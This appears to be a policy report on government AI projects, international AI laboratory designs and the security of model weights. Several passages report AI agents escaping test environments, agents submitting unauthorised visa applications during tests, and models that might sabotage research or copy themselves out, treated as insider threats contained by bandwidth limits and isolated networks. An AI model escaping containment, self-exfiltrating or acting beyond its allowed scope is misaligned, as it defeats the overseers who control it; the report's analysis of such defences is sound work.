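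Supporters of a single project must also account for the government's record, including the Energy Department's slow progress in leasing its land. Even Aschenbrenner expects officials to act late and clumsily. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for funding for his early work on chain reactions and received only $6,000. The full American bomb programme did not begin until December 1941, more than two years after Albert Einstein's letter to the president. Aschenbrenner also points out that Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks when Covid arrived. Congress can provide money quickly in an emergency, but choosing managers, merging rival teams and clearing hundreds of researchers for secret work would take much longer.

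### Powers the government already has

Supporters of a project mention the Defense Production Act of 1950 more often than any other legal tool. The Act gives government orders priority and lets the president direct scarce materials to defence, finance new production and collect information from industry. These powers would achieve much of the Commission's plan, since the government could put its orders for chips and turbines ahead of Amazon's or Microsoft's.

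The Act does not provide the power Ackerman wants. The original version allowed the president to requisition some property, with compensation, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Berg and Ho are also wrong to suggest that the Act would let a project requisition power plants.

A merger would also need more than this Act. The president can use the Act to approve agreements between competitors for national defence, and those agreements then have some protection from antitrust law. They might cover shared security work or a common reserve of chips, but they would be a weak legal basis for merging the whole industry, so Aschenbrenner's project would probably need a new law.

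Two administrations have used the Act, or threatened to use it, on AI developers. In October 2023 Biden used it to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their largest models, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. It therefore remains unclear whether the Act could force a company to change a product or only to deliver an existing one sooner.

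The government's other powers, such as export licences and conditions in its own contracts, leave research decisions with the companies. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 created a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

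### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which run much of the computing that the developers use, did not sign. Trump calls the commitments "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

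The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place.
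- By the same date, each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

Specific dates improve on the original promise. But each company will hire its own auditor, and there is no announced penalty for missing a date or failing an audit. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards for those audits, and a regulator can punish an auditor who ignores them.

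A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees this work. Trump announced it on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The president's science advisers, led by Sacks, are preparing a risk study for the task force.

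Its most concrete task is to set up a system through which companies would report hacks, security breaches and dangerous behaviour by their models. The charter raises the question of whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In an early case that showed the need for the system, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton said his officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and fix the problem. He also said a company is responsible for what its product does.

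The Force has so far announced no power to order a company to do anything, and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A separate Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, is partly responsible for enforcing existing law. It will coordinate cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objects that the Force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her criticism is fair, since the Force, like the Genesis Mission, could end with a change of president.

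The Force has no known laboratory, chips or research budget, so it is very different from the project Aschenbrenner predicted, but it could make such a project easier to start. A legal duty to report incidents would give officials much more information about what the companies are building, and a serious accident or theft might persuade Congress to go further. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

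## Proposals for a shared international AI laboratory

Some researchers want several governments to develop advanced AI together, so that neither one company nor one country controls it. They often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts behind the phrase. The proposals range from an open research institute to a worldwide monopoly. By early December 2026, no government was known to have adopted any of the larger proposals, but seven European countries had just announced a modest joint laboratory.

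### How CERN is run and paid for

CERN's members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has about 25 members and spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member has one vote on the governing council but contributes according to its national income, with Germany paying about a fifth of the total. A budget needs two-thirds of the members voting, so if all 25 vote, any nine can block it.

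CERN's council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN does no military work and must publish its results or make them generally available. Members can withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security, but they have few reasons to do so in particle physics.

Supporters of a shared laboratory mostly want pooled funds, a single large site, shared results and votes for member states. The three designs below all pool money or computing under some form of government control, but none includes a commitment to share all its results.

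### Three designs

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; partial members later | Any country that signs a treaty, ideally led by the United States and China | Nine founders led by the United States; others can buy shares |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | None given | No total; members invest in proportion to their shares |
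| Security | Open work at partner institutions; sensitive work by in-house teams | One site, cut off from the internet, with close monitoring of staff | Data centres in several countries; encrypted model weights split between the founders |
| Ownership of models | Presumably the institution, which releases, licenses or runs them according to risk | Not specified; signatories share the benefits | The consortium |
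| Private laboratories | Can advise, invest and license models | Must stop advanced work | Develop models under contract; need approval for large training runs of their own |

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Outside teams would do much of the open research, and in-house teams would handle work that could help an attacker. The laboratory would let anyone download its early models, but it would become less open, and so less like CERN, as its models became more capable. Once models were too dangerous to release openly, it would license their weights to approved companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access.

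Only governments would vote, partly in proportion to what they had invested, but the plan leaves the exact weights and thresholds to negotiation. The budget comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations. This budget would be seven or eight times what CERN spends each year. About €25 billion of it would go on data centres, enough for roughly 0.7 gigawatts at the Columbia Business School prices. The laboratory could do good research with this money, but it would struggle to keep up with the leading developers, particularly because it would have to replace its chips after about four years.

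Petropoulos and colleagues recommend making the laboratory an EU Joint Undertaking, like EuroHPC, because negotiating a new treaty organisation would take years. EuroHPC started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, but a quick start does not guarantee quick work later. It had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 and has repeatedly delayed its gigafactory tender.

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) responds mainly to the fear of losing control of AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because it may become dangerous during training. They would make MAGIC the only body in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud companies to prevent large training runs elsewhere and would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. MAGIC would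 begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build safer versions, and stop if it could not prove them safe. A later version of the plan, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight", but Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain who would vote or how.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations for training runs outside MAGIC. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about training, the cluster that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra could perform that many operations in about an hour and a half. Such a limit would now stop much ordinary commercial work, and inspectors would find such short jobs hard to detect. Hausenloy and colleagues also proposed lowering the limit as training methods improved, which would make both problems worse.

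The MAGIC proposal acknowledges that it does not address whether governments would agree to its terms. It cites as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But industry had substitutes that did the same job, whereas the specialised AI systems that MAGIC would still permit could not replace general models. The proposal also cites the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, although Soviet spies penetrated the project.

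The third design copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up in 1964. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote. It could block any decision, but needed allied votes worth another 12.5 per cent to pass important ones. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

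Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with it, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. The plan leaves out Taiwan so that China could join more easily later. The consortium would pay one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop AGI. Members would need the consortium's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, about two months of computing on the Astra cluster.

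Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight smaller founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares, so they would have to provide $150 billion. An equal split would be about $19 billion each, or roughly 7 per cent of New Zealand's annual economic output, so the smallest founders would probably need smaller shares. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and supports it only tentatively.

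### Who could block the release of a model

Under Forethought's plan, if the American government wanted the consortium to publish the weights of a new model, this would be a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Voting power depends on shares, but companies that buy shares cannot vote. Another 10 per cent of the shares would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and it is unclear from the plan whether non-members could vote with them.

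The result depends on who buys the remaining 23 per cent. The table assumes that the consortium counts only shares that carry a vote.

| Who can vote | Total votes | American share | Extra votes the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder, because countries buy all of the 23 per cent | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Everyone except companies, which buy all of the 23 per cent | 77 | 67.5% | None |
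| Only the nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If every share carries a vote, the United States needs nearly all of its co-founders' 15 votes, or support from other countries, to reach two-thirds. If companies buy the remaining shares, it can reach two-thirds alone, and its co-founders have to rely on the rule that six founders must agree. That rule lets any four co-founders block the release, even though they would hold only 7.5 per cent of the shares if the eight smaller founders had equal stakes.

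But the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's plan leaves out the founders' rule. Under that draft, the United States could publish a model that every ally wanted to keep secret. The allies should insist that the treaty include the rule, since it is their main protection.

CERN's voting rule would give the United States one vote in nine and no veto, which it would be very unlikely to accept. Weighted voting is also common where members contribute very different amounts of money. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have used it from the start, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*.

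Votes would matter little if the American government seized the data centres on its territory, which would hold half of the consortium's computing power. Forethought therefore proposes that six founders must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, if this is technically possible, and that the leaders of every founding country have access to a switch that shuts down the data centres. The switches would not help if someone had already copied the decrypted weights to other computers.

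### Whether the comparison with CERN holds

CERN's members have little to gain by leaving, because they cannot take the collider with them and the discovery of a particle has little immediate commercial or military value. An AI laboratory's most valuable product would be a trained model, stored as a file that can be copied. A country that left with a copy, or with researchers who knew how to make another model, would have a good start on a rival project and strong commercial and military reasons to begin one.

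Since 1961, a CERN member has normally been able to leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. Petropoulos and colleagues write that members commit to at least seven years of funding, but that requirement covered only the first seven years after the convention took effect in 1954. CERN's council can also set a minimum period for taking part in a particular programme, which would be a more useful rule for an AI laboratory to copy. The laboratory could use it to make members help pay for a data centre until its chips needed replacing.

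CERN's security exception would also matter much more in AI. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a government defend its own networks or attack someone else's, so members could reasonably claim that much of their best work was too sensitive to share. A ban on military work would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

Forethought replies that Intelsat shows countries can share a technology with great commercial and strategic value. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. This is a good answer on commerce, because members earned money by staying, but a weaker one on military use. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret communications, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them. An AI consortium would lose much of its purpose if its members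 kept separate military AI projects. Intelsat also lost business once regional satellites and fibre-optic cables offered an alternative, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Another reply is that AGI could be so valuable that even a small share would be worth having. Forethought adds that the United States depends on its allies for chipmaking far more than it did for satellites, which gives those allies bargaining power. These are good reasons for countries to join, but AGI's value would also increase the reward for leaving the project and taking the model.

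Petropoulos and colleagues would limit leaks by giving partial members access only to less sensitive work, and by suspending or expelling members that passed on technology. Expulsion might deter some governments, but it would not recover a stolen model. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multinational project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. That may be too pessimistic for a small group of close allies, and private companies also have trouble keeping secrets. But each new member adds people who could leak, so a laboratory open to the whole world would be the hardest to protect.

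MAGIC would make it illegal for a country that leaves to continue the work elsewhere. This could work only if almost every country with enough chips, including the United States and China, helped enforce the ban.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Next Web (2024) reported that in July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. By February 2025 she was using the comparison to promote the EU's gigafactories, which have no shared research staff. A Commission spokeswoman later called the reference to CERN symbolic and said the initiative was normally aimed at EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could therefore be left out.

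The EU has a research pilot, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes as a virtual "CERN for AI". According to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, the Commission launched it in November 2025 with €107 million and promised another €600 million for researchers' computing time at gigafactories. No gigafactory has opened yet. The pilot's budget is about a three-hundredth of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted.

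RAISE also has no central laboratory. One of its first competitions, the European Commission's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science (RAISE pilot) (RIA)*, funds a network of existing laboratories that use AI to study materials. In June 2026 the Commission was still looking for members of an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Commission hopes to expand RAISE under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

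Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and other companies pledged help for RAISE in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Google promised $3 million in cloud credits and access to its scientific models for up to 200 researchers, whom the Commission will choose (BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*). That is about $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled, enough to use existing models but not to train a large one. CERN is working with Mistral on Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. They have not announced a budget or completion date, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

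The European Future AI Initiative, a newer project, is closer to what the Centre for Future Generations proposed. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The countries plan to form a public consortium that will own a non-profit laboratory, and other states can join. The laboratory will hire its own researchers and choose its own projects, including models that predict how physical scenes change and tools for scientific research.

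The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including AMD and the German group Schwarz, have promised contributions worth €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven countries are also considering providing 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running constantly. If the countries could combine all of that time for one training run, it would equal about 42,000 chips running for 100 days, less than half the number in the Astra cluster. They have not said which sites would provide the time, so even a run of that size may not be possible.

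The founders say they want open science but also expect to create companies from some of the results. They have not decided how to license the models or whether to publish the weights. They should settle this before partner companies start paying, because one that contributes a large part of the budget may ask for exclusive rights.

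## Protecting AI models at government-hosted sites

Putting a data centre on government land makes an AI model harder for burglars and saboteurs to reach, but it does little to stop hackers or a dishonest employee. A thief would mainly want the model's weights, which take up terabytes for a frontier model but would fit on a few portable drives. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels that developers and their critics often use to describe how well a company protects its weights. A well-guarded site can supply much of the physical protection a model needs, but location alone does not meet even the lowest level.

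### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could use each. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to increasingly capable attackers.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Protection of the site |
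|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews | Guards; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
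| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights in use; four layers | More guards and sensors; a log of every entry; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; extremely reliable suppliers; eight layers | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous inspection of devices |

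Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority a state gives to obtaining the model. According to RAND, the top states can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but give only a handful the priority and resources assumed in SL5.

Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another, because a thief needs only one way in. A company that spends heavily on guards gains very little if it leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

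The specialists agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2. RAND offers the lists of measures as a starting point, not a complete standard. It concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and expected that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

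The original levels also cover only the theft of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar scale to the research ideas behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal them. Someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation, so a fence around the computers protects the weights much better than it protects these ideas.

### Revising the top level

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of detailed rules for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It adds sabotage to the threats covered and extends protection to research software and to the data that goes into and comes out of a model.

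The design is for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, not for a public chatbot. The model runs on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection restricts how fast data can leave.

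If a site's outgoing connection is limited to one megabit a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about six months, even if the thief had the whole connection. The same connection could carry around twenty 1,000-word answers a second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for a popular public service. Some of RAND's specialists considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both sides may be right about different uses, because a limit that suits internal research could make a commercial service impossible.

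AI agents left their test environments in 2026, so a site must contain its models as well as keep intruders out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a type of insider threat. Many of the same defences apply, since a slow connection delays the transfer of weights whether a spy or the model is sending them. Their draft also confines experiments that AI models write and run to restricted environments outside the enclaves. But it includes no measures specifically for a misbehaving model, which physical guards would not detect. A government landlord could at least require a tested way to cut the site's outside connections quickly, and specify who can use it.

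Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This affects sites now being planned, because builders cannot easily add radio shielding or secure entrances to a finished hall. A campus like Paducah, due for completion in 2031 or 2032, may never be suitable for SL5 unless the developer decides on these features before construction.

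### How secure developers are now

Outside estimates put the leading developers well below SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates them at roughly SL3. It also reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, but a company at SL3 should still control contractors' access.

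Other estimates are lower. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critic's review of published plans, interprets OpenAI's as SL2 or slightly better. It found that Google DeepMind recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) criticises a framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, for citing the same three levels without specifying the measures for each. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that did so would not meet even SL2.

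The developers have published too little for outsiders to check these estimates. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which describes some of its requirements as major departures from current practice. Their involvement suggests that the companies take the gap seriously, though the officers may not endorse every requirement. No leading developer is known to have claimed that it meets SL5.

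In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops US federal technical standards, released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written with its AI testing centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centres lack established security standards, and they call the hardware supply chain "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured". They also warn that malicious code in firmware, the low-level software inside chips and servers, can survive even if the operator wipes the machine and reinstalls everything else.

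The draft covers the computers and leaves the fence, buildings, staff, power and cooling to separate work. The agenda for a workshop that month lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). Officials negotiating a lease now therefore have several unfinished documents to choose from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting with a proven general standard and adding rules for AI. That seems the sensible approach for a lease too, because Trump's order sets no security conditions for Energy Department sites.

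### A private tenant on a leased federal site

In a hypothetical case, an AI company rents a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips on the grounds of a working nuclear site. A property developer owns the building and the government guards the land. The company trains its best model there, and security at its other sites is at about SL3.

| Protection | What the location can supply |
|---|---|
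| Fence, guards and alarms | Most of it, if the data centre stays inside the secure perimeter |
| Vetted staff | Checks on people who enter the site, but not automatically on researchers who log in from elsewhere |
| Intelligence about spies and hackers | Warnings, if the government agrees to share them and the company has staff cleared to receive them |
| Trustworthy chips and firmware | Very little |
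| Sound software | Nothing |
| Protection from the tenant's own staff | Searches and entry logs, but no control over what staff do on the computers |
| Safe remote access | Nothing |

The site's physical protection is useful, but it has to extend inside the building. SL3 requires sweeps for hidden devices, and a landlord who guards only the fence cannot carry them out. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a computer. One of the thousands of construction workers on a large site could hide a similar device before the first chips arrive. If the government moves the fence to give a data centre its own entrance, as the Air Force prefers, the tenant loses much of the site's physical protection.

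Government vetting and intelligence may do more to protect AI models than the fence around a federal site. A company cannot search intelligence records for an applicant's links to a foreign service. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the government could share intelligence with developers and open its vetting and penetration-testing programmes to them. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system to find its weak points. None of this requires federal land, so the government could offer the same help to OpenAI on the private parcels at Piketon or to Anthropic in Indiana.

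Officials can require such measures in a lease, but only from companies that choose to sign one, and strict requirements may deter them. Mitch and colleagues identify the same weakness in security rules for companies that sell AI to the government. They expect mandatory standards under a new law to provide the most security, at the greatest cost to the industry.

The chips would come from the same suppliers as those on a private campus. Thiergart and colleagues found that the Blackwell chip relies on a separate processor in the server to protect data in its memory, and that makers of commercial chips do not design them to withstand physical attack. Guards partly make up for this lack of physical protection by keeping attackers away from the machines, but they cannot help if a chip arrives with malicious firmware already installed.

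Remote access is probably the largest gap. The company's researchers might work in San Francisco and its customers could be anywhere, so a hacker with a stolen login wouldn't need to go near the site. Technicians from the developer, the chipmaker and the tenant may also need access to the same machines. Guo and Tomlinson describe the resulting problem of trust, in which the operator must guard against harmful code and attacks by tenants, the model's owner must protect the weights and algorithms from sabotage, and users need their data to stay private. A federal landlord adds another party to this arrangement.

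The company will probably also copy the finished model to other data centres to serve customers. The federal site would protect only one of perhaps dozens of copies, and a thief would choose the easiest to steal. The location would matter little unless the company kept its most valuable model only there, at least for a time.

A federal site alone does not meet any security level, because even SL1 requires login controls that only the tenant or operator can provide. The site could meet most of the site requirements for SL3 and, with the operator's help inside the building, those for SL4. But the imagined company would stay at SL3 until it also had SL4's hardware limits, encryption and software checks. Moving to federal land would raise a company's overall level only if its buildings had been the weakest part of its security.

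Location helps more against physical sabotage. Someone who wants to wreck chillers or transformers usually has to reach them, and a guarded perimeter makes that harder. The perimeter needs to enclose the power plant and the cooling equipment, since damage to either could stop the computers. A perimeter would not prevent a missile strike, a cyberattack on the cooling controls or a subtle change to the training data.

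Hosting a model on a government's land can make it less secure if the model's owner does not trust that government. RAND mostly assumes that states trying to steal models are foreign, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. The same concern applies to American developers at the Abu Dhabi campus.

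### A classified facility run by the government

A classified facility would avoid several of the security gaps left by a lease. The government would decide who could use the computers as well as who could enter the building. It could clear all the staff, keep the machines off the internet and refuse commercial customers. SL5 requires, among other things, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, which the government already has the rules, guards and inspectors to provide. A company can still operate such a site under contract, as Amazon has done with its classified cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014.

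This kind of facility could probably reach SL4 if officials also required the necessary hardware and software measures. SL5 would be harder, because the facility would need much the same commercial chips as everyone else. Classification has not always protected agencies from theft either, and RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

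*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND levels, proposes a national effort to fill the remaining gaps. The effort would be a better use of public money than guarding a few leased campuses, because better chips and secure software would also help developers on private land.

A classified facility takes longer to build. The SL5 draft requires machines that process the protected weights to sit in shielded racks that cut the power of radio emissions by a factor of ten billion. At the standard Nvidia rack size, 100,000 chips would need almost 1,400 shielded racks. A developer could not save money by shielding only one small room, because every chip that trains the model handles its weights. Each extra month of construction at a one-gigawatt campus would cost around $450 million, based on the Carnegie model.

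Daily work would slow down too. Engineers who now change code and rerun it within minutes would have to wait for testing and approval before running the new code in an enclave. They could still try ideas elsewhere on the isolated network, but not directly on the protected model. Two authorised people would have to be in the secure areas at all times, and staff without the highest clearance would need an escort.

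The second drawback is that security clearances make hiring harder. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site with a commercial interest in the subject, reasonably calls staff vetting "a central line of defense". But the US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the country are foreign nationals. Clearing a large team can also take many months. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private alternative with five grades of vetting, interviews for the most sensitive jobs and new checks every 13 months for the top grade. This could let a company keep its foreign researchers, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough against a top intelligence service.

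A developer could limit the problem by clearing only those who need direct access to the weights. Some of RAND's specialists wanted no more than a few dozen people to have that access, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The limit is more realistic if most researchers can use the model through software that does not let them copy it.

The third drawback is the loss of outside scrutiny. Independent testers would need clearances, and officials could stop them from publishing what they found. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine how outsiders could test models securely. One of their main recommendations is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations.

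Tight security still leaves room for independent scrutiny, because many tests require long, detailed use of a model but no copy of its weights. Testers could work on the secure site, using the same restricted software as most of the staff. They would also need permission to publish their main conclusions, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Otherwise, the public would have to trust the government's account of the model without being able to check it.
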